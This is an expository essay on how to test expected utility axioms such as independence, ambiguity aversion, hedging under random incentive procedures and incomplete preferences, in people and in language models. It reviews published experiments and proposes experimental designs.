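An expected utility maximizer that makes random errors can appear to show the common ratio effect. With u(4,000) = 1 and u(3,000) = 0.85, the expected utility of a sure 3,000 exceeds that of an 80% chance of 4,000 by 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05. Dividing both probabilities by four reduces the gap to 0.2125 − 0.20 = 0.0125. Under the noisy choice model with k = 20, this chooser takes the sure 3,000 in 73% of trials but the 25% chance of 3,000 in only 56%. A researcher who expected equal percentages would conclude that the chooser had violated independence, even though its utilities were the same in both choices.

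Echenique and Tserenjigmid call the comparison of percentages the weak test. They recommend a strong test, which compares only the majority choice in each pair. Scaling shrinks a gap in expected utility but can't change its sign, so 73% and 56% pass the strong test. Kahneman and Tversky's result fails it because the majority choice switched.

Whether the weak test is biased depends on where the randomness comes from. In the noisy choice model, the error is added to the overall value of each option and stays the same size when the probabilities shrink. In random expected utility, the alternative Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer, the chooser's utilities for the prizes vary between occasions, but it always maximizes expected utility given its utilities at the time. If its utility for 3,000 is more than 80% of its utility for 4,000 on 73% of occasions, it chooses the 3,000 option 73% of the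 time in both pairs.

Language models could have either kind of noise. When a model answers immediately, the letter comes from a random draw based on the logits, which works like an error on the whole option. When a model reasons first, it may arrive at different values for the prizes each time, which is closer to random expected utility. The strong test is unbiased under both, so the researcher doesn't have to know which applies.

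But the strong test needs a lot of data. If a researcher puts each question to the chooser above only ten times, the majority answer will appear to switch from the sure 3,000 to the 20% chance of 4,000 about 21% of the time. With 250 repetitions, this happens about 2% of the time. Many studies of language models use ten repetitions or fewer.

### Comparing prices instead of choices

In 2024, McGranaghan and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem by asking subjects to name two sums. One is the sure sum that the subject considers as good as an 80% chance of the larger prize. The other is the sum for which a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of the larger prize. Expected utility theory predicts that the two sums will be equal. The researchers found little systematic evidence of the common ratio effect in people's answers.

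Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that noise can distort the average of these sums too. Suppose utility is the square root of money and the prize is $25. An 80% chance of winning it has a utility of 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the correct answer is $16 in both questions. Now suppose the chooser's error is equally likely to add or subtract 0.5 units of utility. In the question with a sure sum, it answers $12.25 or $20.25, which average $16.25. In the scaled-down question, the same error has four times the effect on the sum, because the sum counts for only a quarter of its utility. The answers are $4 or $36, which average $20, so a researcher comparing the averages would wrongly find a common ratio effect.

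Counting how often one sum exceeds the other works better than comparing averages. The count is reliable if the errors in the two answers are independent and symmetric. Asking a language model for each answer in a separate conversation makes the errors independent, but they may not be symmetric.

The evidence on people depends heavily on which test is used. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reanalyzed 143 experiments from a survey that Blavatskyy and colleagues published in 2023. Under the weak test, 79% of them show a common ratio effect, while under the strong test 41% show it and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments, 10% show each effect under the strong test.

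Whether the test detects reversals depends heavily on the amounts used. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a prospect theory chooser facing 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. It reversed its choice in only 383 of them (10.5%), and in all 383 the sure amount was between 80% and 120% of the gamble's expected value. If a researcher picks amounts arbitrarily and a language model never reverses, that is very weak evidence of consistency, because a chooser that seriously distorts probabilities would pass most of the same questions.

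A test can also be too tolerant to be useful. Some researchers accept any pattern that random errors could have produced, as long as the chooser never picks its less preferred option more than half the time. In 10,000 simulated experiments on a chooser that followed prospect theory, this tolerant test rejected expected utility 3 times, while the strong test rejected it 9,727 times.

### Mixtures that should rank in between

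The prediction that a mixture ranks between its parts is strictest when the parts are equally good, because the mixture must then be exactly as good as both. The earlier chooser that squares every probability and has u(B) = 0.49 is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.7 and C otherwise. An even mixture of the two gives A with probability 0.35, B with 0.5 and C with 0.15. The chooser values this mixture at 0.35² + (0.85² − 0.35²) × 0.49 ≈ 0.42, which is less than the 0.49 it assigns to each part, so it prefers either part to a coin flip between them.

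The researcher uses the procedure for probability equivalents to find the gamble that the system ranks as equal to B, mixes that gamble with B, and asks the system to choose between the mixture and each part. The answers should split evenly in both comparisons.

Buchanan and Foster ran a related test by gradually changing one portfolio into another. The log-odds of their models' choices changed smoothly and in one direction. But their portfolios consist of an expected return and a standard deviation, so a portfolio halfway between two others is not a coin flip between them. The result shows that the models respond sensibly to gradual changes, but it does not test independence.

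A chooser can satisfy this condition and still fail Allais's test, so the two tests are not interchangeable.

### One stage or two

The researcher can describe the same mixture in one stage or two. In one stage, the scaled-down pair is a 25% chance of B or a 20% chance of A, with C otherwise. In two stages, the researcher tells the model that it has a 75% chance of getting C, and asks it to commit now to either B for certain or an 80% chance of A in the remaining 25% of cases. The final probabilities are the same in both versions, so a model that satisfies reduction should make the same choice in both.

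Comparing the two versions helps explain a reversal. Suppose a model prefers B for certain to an 80% chance of A, but prefers a 20% chance of A to a 25% chance of B. If it picks B in the two-stage version, mixing in C did not change its ranking but multiplying out the probabilities did, so the model violates reduction. If it picks the chance of A in the two-stage version as well, mixing in C was enough to change its ranking.

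The result also shows whether the random-question procedure is safe to use with the model, since the procedure can fail for a chooser that satisfies reduction but violates independence. The researcher should run the test with reasoning on and off, because a model can easily multiply 25% by 80% when reasoning is on. The two prompts should match as closely as possible in length and wording, because the two-stage version mentions a sure outcome and the one-stage version doesn't.

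### A map of one small model's preferences

Two pairs of choices test independence at only a few points. A probability triangle shows a much larger set of lotteries at once. Take all gambles that pay $0, $50 or $100. Let x be the chance of $0 and y the chance of $100, so the chance of $50 is 1 − x − y. If u($100) = 1, u($0) = 0 and u($50) = v, a gamble's expected utility is

y + (1 − x − y)v = v − vx + (1 − v)y

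All gambles with the same expected utility lie on a straight line with slope v/(1 − v). With v = 0.7, for example, every line has a slope of 7/3. Independence therefore requires the chooser's indifference curves to be straight and parallel. If mixtures always rank between their parts, the curves are straight but may have different slopes. The usual answers to Allais's pairs require steeper curves in one part of the triangle than in another.

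Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, mapped the triangle for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model. In each of 3,000 rounds, the model chose between the gamble it had picked in the previous round and a new random one, without seeing the earlier rounds. It keeps gambles it likes for longer, so the share of rounds in which it holds a gamble shows how much it likes that gamble. Under the noisy choice model, this share is proportional to exp(kU), where U is the gamble's utility. Gambles that appear equally often therefore have equal utility, and joining them gives the indifference curves.

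Neither expected utility theory nor cumulative prospect theory reproduced the overall pattern. This counts against both theories for this model, but the evidence is limited because Zhu and colleagues compared the pictures by eye, used one set of parameters for prospect theory, and smoothed the data, which could make straight lines look curved. They also asked the model for the most it would pay for each gamble, which produced a coarser and clearly different map. Since the map depended on the type of question, the model may not have a single ranking of gambles for any theory to fit.

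### Do fitted utilities average correctly?

Mazeika and colleagues ran the first large study that compared lotteries with sure outcomes in language models. They collected choices over 500 outcomes from 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle.

One test of expected utility added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, to the list of outcomes. The fit gave each lottery its own utility, as it did for sure outcomes. The test then compared this utility with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes, weighted by their stated probabilities. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models.

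They found the same trend when the prompt stated no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The gap between the two values for such events had a correlation of about −0.68 with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. This comparison also requires a probability for each candidate, and if those probabilities differ from what the model believes, the gap includes that error too.

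Even when the probabilities are stated, the gap tests both expected utility and the assumption used to fit the scale, which is that the model's errors have the same structure in every comparison.

An earlier example shows how the assumption about errors can fail on its own. A model has u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.7 and u(C) = 0, but the description of C is vague, so the fit puts B at 0.4. Suppose the researcher adds a coin flip between A and C. Its true utility is 0.5, so the model correctly prefers B, and a fit that matches this preference must place the flip below 0.4. But the fitted utilities of A and C still average 0.5, so the researcher finds a gap of more than 0.1 even though the model maximizes expected utility perfectly.

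A gap of zero for every lottery would be strong evidence of independence, because a ranking based on such averages satisfies it. Mazeika and colleagues found only that the gap shrinks in more capable models, which could be because those models answer more consistently. Their fitted utilities then contain less random error, which makes the gap smaller even if they treat lotteries the same way as less capable models do. It would be useful to compare the gap with that of a simulated chooser that is equally consistent but ranks lotteries by their worst outcome.

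The fitted utilities contain some error. A critic who reran part of the study noticed that they sometimes rank $600,000 above $800,000. The study's first author replied that the algorithm queries only a fraction of the pairs, and that querying all of them often corrects the order.

The critic also objected that the size of the utilities depends on how the questions are worded. The original questions asked which of two states of the world the model preferred, such as one where people of a certain religion survive a terminal illness. GPT-4o-mini's explanations suggested that it was judging which news was more welcome. When the critic's prompts also specified who would die under each option, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and nationalities. The first author answered that the new prompts describe different states of the world and should get different utilities,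 but agreed that the models have no single utility function for all purposes.

This matters for the lottery test because an average depends on the size of the utilities as well as their order. Mazeika and colleagues report that fitted utilities correlate strongly across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels. But a high correlation over a varied list mostly shows that the model always rates the best outcomes far above the worst. The gaps between similar outcomes could still change a lot.

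Researchers could test independence directly, without the assumption about noise. They would take pairs of outcomes from the list, mix each outcome in a pair with the same third outcome, and check whether the majority choice stays the same. If it does, the model may still satisfy expected utility with differently spaced utilities, even where the fitted ones don't average correctly.

### Axiom tests with and without reasoning

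*Sparks of Rationality* tests models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Across model families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often. They also did better in an appendix that scores the axioms separately. Models without reasoning often failed even simple requirements, so the researchers measured utilities only in models that reasoned.

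The independence test compares a choice between two lotteries with the choice after both are mixed with a common lottery. In the printed example, the mixtures are a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, each with $10 otherwise. The first is better whatever the chooser's attitude to risk, because it offers more money with the same probability. A chooser that violates independence by squaring probabilities would still pick it, as would nearly anyone who shows Allais's pattern. If most of the questions are like this one, a high score shows that the model prefers more money to less, but is little evidence that it satisfies independence.

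The continuity test asks a model to choose between $20 for certain and a gamble with a p% chance of $30 and $10 otherwise, as p rises from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The model should switch to the gamble once and stay there, and its score falls if it switches back, so noisy answers can lower the score even when the model's utilities satisfy continuity. Suppose a model has a utility of 0.5 for $20, on a scale from 0 for $10 to 1 for $30, and follows the noisy choice model with k = 11. If it answers each of the 21 questions once, it will switch exactly once in only about 18% of runs. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from steadier answers.

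In both tests, the researchers also told the model that its goal was to maximize its monetary gain, to make sure that it ranked the options in a known order. But this means the score measures how well a model follows a goal it has been given.

In separate experiments without this instruction, Qwen3-4B behaved almost the same way when it reasoned. It took gambles when their expected value exceeded the sure amount, refused them when it didn't, and gave probabilities nearly the correct weight, although it still avoided bets with unknown odds. With reasoning off, models' choices often barely depended on expected value. The gambles in these experiments had winning chances between 30% and 70%, so the results don't cover the 1% and 99% chances that make Allais's pairs difficult.

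### What newer models would do

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which is unrelated to *Mind the Gap*, fits prospect theory to the risky choices of several newer models. Two of its parameters matter here. An exponent determines how utility rises with money, and a weighting parameter equals 1 if the chooser uses probabilities as stated. The fits were close for three models:

| Model | Exponent | Weighting parameter | Correlation with choices |
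|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

These numbers look close to expected utility, but they predict that some models will switch between Kahneman and Tversky's two questions. For Gemini-Pro, 3,000 is worth 79% as much as 4,000. Under Tversky and Kahneman's usual weighting formula, it treats an 80% chance of 4,000 as about 75%, so it should take the sure 3,000. In the scaled-down pair, a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 23.6% as much as a sure 4,000, and a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 22.2% as much, so it should switch to the larger prize. DeepSeek-R1 should switch too, while GPT-5.1 should take the larger prize both times. These predictions come from fitted curves, and the margins are small. A researcher could check them by asking each question a few hundred times.

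*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also gave Allais's problem to six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, and asked them to answer as particular participants. The correlation between the simulated and real answers was between 0.02 and 0.08, so the models could barely predict which people would choose which option. The result measures imitation and doesn't show whether the models' own choices satisfy independence.

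### Choosing or calculating

A model that calculates expected values will pass every independence test that uses money. An expected value is a weighted sum, so mixing the same lottery equally into both options can't change which one has the higher value. It is then unclear whether the model's answers show a preference or only a calculation.

The written reasoning in *Sparks of Rationality* somewhat supports the exercise view. When Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote that an AI has no preferences and can't receive money. It then tried to work out which answer the user expected and went back and forth between indifference and the larger amount. It concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered $30.

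Models may also recognize famous questions. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gave older models questions based on prospect theory, including one about loss aversion and one about diminishing sensitivity to larger amounts. Llama 3 70B always gave the rational answer to both. GPT-4 always gave the rational answer to the first but the typical human answer to the second, possibly because it had learned different answers to different textbook problems. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tries to prevent recognition by offering ChatGPT and Qwen lotteries in invented currencies called Tenits and Tanas. It also tells the models how groups of people have chosen, to see whether the models copy them, and attributes the models' biases to imitation.

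However, an AI system that calculates may still have preferences. A person who works out expected values before investing still prefers the investment they choose. If a preference is a disposition to choose, the question is whether the system keeps that disposition when nobody asks it to calculate. We can't judge this when the prompt tells the system to maximize money, because the utilities in the calculation then come from the prompt.

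Lotteries over tasks avoid this problem, because tasks have no amounts to average. The researcher could measure u(B), choose percentages that make Allais's pairs close, and give the model whichever task the lottery selects. If the model's majority choices over hundreds of repetitions and several wordings kept the same direction after mixing, the consistency would have to come from how it values the tasks.

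## When a coin flip is preferred to both of its results

The tests of independence so far used lotteries with stated odds. A chooser can pass all of them and still violate the axiom when the odds are unknown. If it dislikes unknown odds, it may prefer a coin flip between two bets with unknown odds to either bet alone, which expected utility theory rules out.

### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an undisclosed ratio. Many people prefer the known urn when betting on red, and also prefer it when betting on black. The first choice implies that they think red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and the second implies the same for black. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so no belief about the unknown urn fits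 both choices.

Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg thought that many people who show it choose as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, even though they don't expect the worst.

Another of Ellsberg's examples resembles Allais's pairs. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The only change in the second pair is that yellow also wins in both bets, so under subjective expected utility the ranking should stay the same.

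### The maxmin rule

The best-known rule that allows such choices comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*. The chooser has a set of probabilities instead of a single one, calculates an act's expected utility under each, and judges the act by the lowest result:

V(f) = min over p in the set of Σₛ p(s)u(f(s))

Suppose a model estimates that the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. If it wins, it gets task A, worth 1; otherwise it gets task C, worth 0.

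| Option | Chance of red is 0.3 | Chance of red is 0.7 | Value under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Bet on black | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Known 40% chance of A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin flip between the two bets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whichever color is drawn, the coin flip has a 50% chance of selecting the bet on that color, so it gives a 50% chance of A however many red balls the urn holds. The flip is preferred to the known 40% chance, which is preferred to both of the bets the flip selects between.

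This violates independence. The model prefers the known 40% chance to the bet on red, but mixing each of them half and half with the bet on black reverses the ranking. The mixture with the 40% chance has a worst case of 0.35, while the mixture with the bet on red is the coin flip, worth 0.5.

Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only for mixtures with a constant act, which gives the same lottery in every state. Mixing in a constant act can't offset one unknown with another. If the model mixes the 40% chance and the bet on red each with C for certain, their values fall to 0.2 and 0.15, and their order stays the same. A maxmin chooser maximizes expected utility when the odds are known, so neither Allais's pairs nor the common ratio test would detect one.

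The maxmin rule is too pessimistic to describe most people. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analyzed investment choices by 154 people, including choices where the odds were unknown. They fitted a milder rule, which averages an act's worst and best cases with weights α and 1−α. The typical α was just above one half, whereas the maxmin rule requires α = 1. With α = 0.55, the bet on red would be worth 0.48. People also differed a lot. The milder rule was the better description for 43% of them, and a model with a single set of probabilities was better for 45%.

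In *Making the Anscombe-Aumann approach to ambiguity suitable for descriptive applications*, Trautmann and Wakker (2018) found that people were more willing to accept unknown odds for losses than for gains. This pattern violates even the weaker independence condition, because mixing in a constant act can turn gains into losses. A researcher who tests a model only with prizes may therefore miss how it treats unknown risks of harm.

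### How answers hedge each other

Suppose a researcher asks the maxmin model two questions, "red or the known 40% chance?" and "black or the known 40% chance?". Asked either one alone, the model takes the 40% chance. Under the random-question procedure, which makes truthful answers best for anyone who satisfies expected utility theory, it can do better by answering falsely:

| Answers | Value before the draw |
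|---|---|
| The 40% chance both times | 0.40 |
| One bet and one 40% chance | 0.35 |
| Both bets | 0.50 |

If each question is equally likely to count, taking both bets gives the model the coin flip it likes. The researcher sees it choose both red and black over a known 40% chance, and wrongly concludes that it doesn't mind unknown odds. Correcting only one of the false answers would lower the value from 0.50 to 0.35, whereas it would raise the value if the model's preferences satisfied independence.

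The problem differs from Holt's, because this model treats known odds exactly as expected utility theory requires. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude Using the Random Incentive System*, show that it also affects probability equivalents. Suppose the model states the known chance of A that is as good as each bet, and the researcher pays with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism for one of the two bets, drawn at random. The truthful reports are 0.3 and 0.3. But if the model reports the same number r for both bets, the unknown ratio cancels out, and the whole experiment is worth

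½(1 + r − r²)

This is 0.605 at r = 0.3 and reaches its maximum of 0.625 at r = 0.5. The model therefore reports 0.5 for both.

Baillon and colleagues prove that a maxmin chooser's best reports always add up to 1, even if its range of probabilities doesn't include one half. If the chance of red is between 0.6 and 0.8, a bet on red is worth 0.6 to the chooser and a bet against red is worth 0.2, but its best reports are 0.6 and 0.4. Checking whether the two reported matching probabilities add up to less than 1 therefore won't reveal the chooser's ambiguity aversion.

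In *Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022), the same economists tested whether people hedge. More than 400 people saw two bags, each with two poker chips. The known bag held one red and one blue chip, while the unknown bag could hold any combination. A winning bet paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one, so choosing the known bag meant giving up 20 cents of the prize to avoid the unknown odds.

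One group picked a color and then a bag, and 50% chose the known bag. The other groups chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a random draw decided which answer counted. In these groups, 25–29% chose the known bag for both colors. Asking six questions instead of two made no difference.

The most common combination of bags was the unknown bag for both colors, which is the hedge. Random answers would produce similar figures, 50% and 25%, but they would make all four combinations equally common. So about half of the people who disliked unknown odds seem to have combined their answers, although Baillon and colleagues can't rule out that they followed a simpler rule of thumb. Halevy's earlier experiment had suggested that combining answers was rare.

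Asking a language model about red and black in separate conversations removes most of the opportunity to hedge. The model could still hedge if it treated its answers as a policy for all its copies and expected them to face bets on the same draw. Using a different urn for each conversation helps because the bets then no longer cancel out. The worst case for a bet on red from one urn can occur together with the worst case for a bet on black from another.

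### When the coin lands before the draw

So far the coin flip has been worth 0.5 because the model considered each color in turn and found a 50% chance of winning either way. It could equally well consider each side of the coin in turn. Heads leaves it with a bet on red and tails with a bet on black, each worth 0.3, so the flip is also worth 0.3 and offers no protection.

In *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, Saito (2014) regards both views as legitimate but thinks the second is more natural if the coin lands before anyone draws the ball. Under subjective expected utility, the two views always agree.

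Saito's model allows for a mixture of the two views. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how far the chooser believes that randomizing removes the uncertainty. In the example, the flip is worth

0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ) = 0.3 + 0.2δ

A researcher could estimate δ by comparing the flip with known chances of A. If the model is indifferent between the flip and a known 44% chance of A, δ is 0.7.

The order also suggests a way to repair the random-question procedure. If the researcher draws the question before the model answers, keeps the result hidden, and draws the ball last, a model that considers each possible question in turn has no reason to hedge. Whichever question counts, the model chooses between a bet worth 0.3 and a known chance worth 0.4. Baillon and colleagues (2021) prove that this makes truthful reports best for a wide range of choosers who dislike ambiguity, provided they follow expected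 utility theory when the odds are known and evaluate the stages in that order.

The repair works only if the chooser cares about the order. If it regards the two orders as equivalent, as Anscombe and Aumann assumed, the hedge still works. Such a chooser must also violate the monotonicity condition that Azrieli and colleagues used to defend the procedure. Under monotonicity, taking the 40% chance twice is better, because the chooser prefers that answer in each question on its own. But if the order doesn't matter, taking both bets gives a 50% chance of A whichever ball comes out, which is better than 40%.

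In the experiment with poker chips, some groups drew a sealed envelope before they answered, and it contained the question that would count. With two questions, 28.7% of people in these groups chose the known bag for both colors, compared with 25.3% when the question was drawn after the chips. The difference was not significant, though Baillon and colleagues had expected the envelopes to help.

In a follow-up with 215 people, they filled the unknown bag only after people had drawn their envelopes, so that someone who feared an unfavorable bag couldn't use the random draw for protection. The share choosing the known bag was still 11 percentage points lower with a random draw than with a single question, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.093). Filling the bag after the draw may reduce hedging in people, but researchers can't rely on it to eliminate hedging.

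With a language model, the researcher can vary the order in the prompt and compare the results. One prompt could say that a sealed envelope already contains the ball, and another that someone will draw it after the coin lands. A maxmin model that considers the stages as they happen will prefer the flip to a known 40% chance only in the first prompt. If a model prefers the flip in both prompts, it either treats the order as irrelevant or prefers the flip for some other reason.

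Asking a model about coin flips also doesn't replace asking it about the urns. Baillon and colleagues cite an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler in which only 6 of 35 ambiguity-averse people also liked randomizing. Subjects were paid for every decision, which may have given them another way to hedge, but the result is still a reason not to infer one attitude from the other. Trautmann and Wakker blame the two-stage structure of Anscombe and Aumann's acts, because people often don't evaluate two-stage gambles by working backwards through the stages.

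### Raiffa's argument

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa used the coin to argue that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. Someone offered a bet on the unknown urn can flip a fair coin, bet on red if it lands heads and bet on black if it lands tails. Whatever the urn contains, this gives a 50% chance of winning, which is all that the known urn offers. Anyone with a coin therefore has no reason to pay extra for the known urn. (Raiffa had already discussed how randomizing can protect against uncertainty in a 1957 book with R. Duncan Luce, as Battigalli and colleagues point out.)

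Saito gives three replies to the argument. First, it assumes that the coin removes the uncertainty, but whether it does depends on how the chooser views the order of events. Second, it assumes that the chooser can pick the color, whereas Ellsberg's questions fix the color in advance. Third, it requires the chooser to stick to the coin's result, but someone who slightly prefers to bet on red may want to ignore the coin if it lands tails.

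The reply about fixed colors seems to me the most damaging to Raiffa's argument, because many real decisions resemble a bet on a fixed color. A model deciding whether to run an untested script can't bet on the script failing instead, so flipping a coin can't protect it from not knowing the odds. The argument is much stronger when both bets are available and someone else enforces the result of the coin flip.

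Language models can also randomize without being offered a coin, because the system draws each token at random. If a model gives equal probability to the letters for red and black, its choice of color is already a coin flip. Battigalli and colleagues suggest that people may make some random choices because they dislike uncertainty, and the same could be true of models.

Hedging by randomizing would mislead anyone who infers utilities from choice frequencies. Suppose a maxmin AI puts the chance of red between 0.35 and 0.7. It values the bet on red at 0.35 and the bet on black at 0.3, so red is better. But if it regards its own random draw as a hedge, its best policy is to choose each color half the time, because with any other split its chance of winning depends on the unknown chance of red. The noisy choice model would assign the two bets equal utility because they are chosen equally often,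 even though the AI values the bet on red more.

### Fairness

A coin flip can also be attractive when all the odds are known. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised this as an objection to using expected utility theory for social decisions. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, with equally strong claims, so that giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben. Expected utility theory then implies that flipping a coin is no better than giving the kidney to Ann outright. Yet many people think the flip is better, because it gives Ben a chance too.

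Maxmin doesn't explain this preference, since the coin's odds are known. A chooser that cares about fairness could satisfy expected utility theory in choices about its own tasks and violate it only when an outcome favors one person over another.

The usual reply is that the outcomes are described incompletely. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "Ann gets the kidney because the hospital picked her" are different outcomes, and the first is better. Suppose the chooser assigns a utility of 0.8 to either patient getting the kidney outright and 1 to either getting it after a fair draw. The coin flip then has an expected utility of 1, so a chooser who prefers it to giving the kidney outright to either patient is maximizing expected utility.

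I find this convincing as a description of what people care about, but it makes the theory harder to test. The axioms require a ranking of every lottery over the listed outcomes, including one that gives "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" for certain. Nobody can offer that lottery, because a draw that Ann is certain to win isn't fair. Describing outcomes in enough detail can also make almost any choice fit independence, as with the regret explanation of the common ratio effect.

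The extra value also distorts measured utilities. Suppose a model values the kidney going to Ann at 1 and to Ben at 0, perhaps because Ann is much more likely to survive, but adds 0.1 to any option that gives both a chance. If a researcher uses gambles between these two outcomes to measure the utility of a third, the model will accept a gamble in place of the third outcome even when Ann's chance is 0.1 below that outcome's true utility, so the researcher will record a utility that is 0.1 too low.

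To keep the theory testable, the researcher should decide before the experiment which features of the procedure count as part of the outcome. If a model prefers the flip because it gives both people a chance, that preference should disappear when both results benefit the same person, such as when the coin decides whether Ann has her operation on Monday or Tuesday. The preference should also weaken if the draw gives Ben only a 1% chance. If the model likes the flip just as much in these cases, fairness doesn't explain its choice.

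A forced choice between two outcomes can't show that a model prefers a coin flip between them. A model that thinks Ann and Ben deserve equal chances still has to name one of them. Over many conversations it may name each about half the time, which would look the same in the data as indifference or random answering.

### Unknown urns in language models

*Sparks of Rationality* includes a version of Ellsberg's test. One urn contained 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other contained 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. The model picked an urn and won a sum such as $30 if the ball drawn from it was red. The researchers varied the prize and randomized the order of the options.

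The models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, and most of them chose the known urn almost every time. The researchers describe this preference as far stronger than typical human ambiguity aversion. Olmo3-7B Instruct mostly chose based on the order of the options, which made it look neutral.

These results don't show whether, or how much, the models dislike unknown odds. Only red balls won, so a model that expected the unknown urn to hold fewer red balls than black would also choose the known urn. It might expect this if it suspected whoever filled the unknown urn of wanting it to lose. Baillon and colleagues make the same point about experiments that ask people about only one color.

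The equal prizes are also a problem, because a model that considers red and black equally likely has no reason to prefer either urn. A very slight liking for the clearer description could then decide its answer every time. A choice rate near 100% shows that the model's answer is stable, but not that it would give up anything to avoid the unknown urn. The 20 cents in the poker chip experiment solved this problem for people.

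The same can be done with tasks by making the known odds slightly worse. The researcher offers the model a choice between a bet on red from the unknown urn and a known 45% chance of A, and in a separate conversation offers a choice between a bet on black and the same 45% chance. If the model takes the 45% chance both times, it acts as if red and black each had a probability below 0.45. No single belief about the urn fits both choices, because the two probabilities must sum to 1. Lowering the known chance until the model switches to the bet shows how strong the model's aversion to unknown odds is. The researcher should describe the urns in an unfamiliar way so that the model doesn't recognize Ellsberg's example.

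Simulated mood also affected the results. When the researchers strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with sadness, Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B chose the known urn less often, as sad people do in some studies. Telling Qwen3-4B in the prompt to act sad made it choose the known urn slightly more often.

### Offering the coin flip in the same menu

A researcher can look for a preference for randomizing by offering a model three options at once: the bet on red, the bet on black, and a coin flip between them. The prompt should say that the model can't change its bet after the coin lands, and the researcher should present the options in each of the six possible orders equally often.

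With noisy answers, it isn't enough that the model sometimes picks the flip. Let the two bets have utilities x and y, so that under subjective expected utility the flip is worth their average, m = (x + y)/2. The noisy choice model then gives

P(flip) = exp(km) / (exp(kx) + exp(ky) + exp(km))

Since exp(km) is the geometric mean of exp(kx) and exp(ky), it never exceeds their ordinary average. The flip's share of choices is therefore at most one third, whatever the utilities and however noisy the choices. The maxmin model in the example would choose the flip 58% of the time with k = 5 and 82% with k = 11. With 100 repetitions, even 58% is about five standard errors above one third.

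A model could still choose the coin flip more than a third of the time because it has no preference and the menu offers no other way to show that. To check, the researcher can make the flip slightly worse, for example by cancelling one in ten of its wins at random. The flip then gives a 45% chance of A. Any model with a single probability for red should prefer one of the plain bets, because either red or black must have a chance of at least 50%. The maxmin model would still prefer the flip, because its worst-case chance of A is 45%, compared with 30% for a plain bet.

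Repeating the menu with an urn known to hold 50 red and 50 black balls helps to identify the cause. If the model still accepts the penalty for choosing the flip, unknown odds can't be the reason. The same comparison works for Ann and Ben, where the penalty is a small chance that neither patient gets the kidney. A model that accepts this penalty when the coin decides between two people, but not when it decides between two days for Ann's operation, probably cares about fairness. If it chooses the flip only when there is no penalty, it may be indifferent between the options or unable to rank them.

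## When options cannot be ranked or will not be traded

A chooser with incomplete preferences has gaps, pairs of options that it neither ranks nor regards as equally good. It may pick each option in such a pair half the time, as an indifferent chooser would, so researchers can't tell a gap from indifference by choice frequencies alone.

The completeness axiom requires a chooser to rank every pair of options, counting indifference as a ranking. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), published before his theory with Anscombe, Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms. He thought it inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as a standard for them. He showed that a chooser who cannot rank some pairs still has a utility function that gives L a higher expected utility than M whenever the chooser prefers L to M. However, a higher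 expected utility doesn't imply a preference. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the paper's theorems, which needed a stronger continuity assumption.

### Several utility functions instead of one

A set of utility functions can describe the gaps exactly. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, dropped completeness, kept transitivity and independence, and strengthened continuity. Their theorem gives a set U of utility functions such that

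L ≽ M exactly when Σₓ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σₓ M(x)u(x) for every u in U

The chooser prefers one lottery to another only if all its utility functions agree. Suppose a model has two of them. Both give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, but one puts B at 0.3 and the other at 0.8. We offer B for certain against a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise:

| Chance of A | If u(B) = 0.3 | If u(B) = 0.8 | The model's preference |
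|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | B is better | B is better | B |
| 50% | Gamble is better | B is better | None |
| 90% | Gamble is better | Gamble is better | Gamble |

The model can't rank B against any gamble that gives A a chance between 0.3 and 0.8, so B has a range instead of a single probability equivalent.

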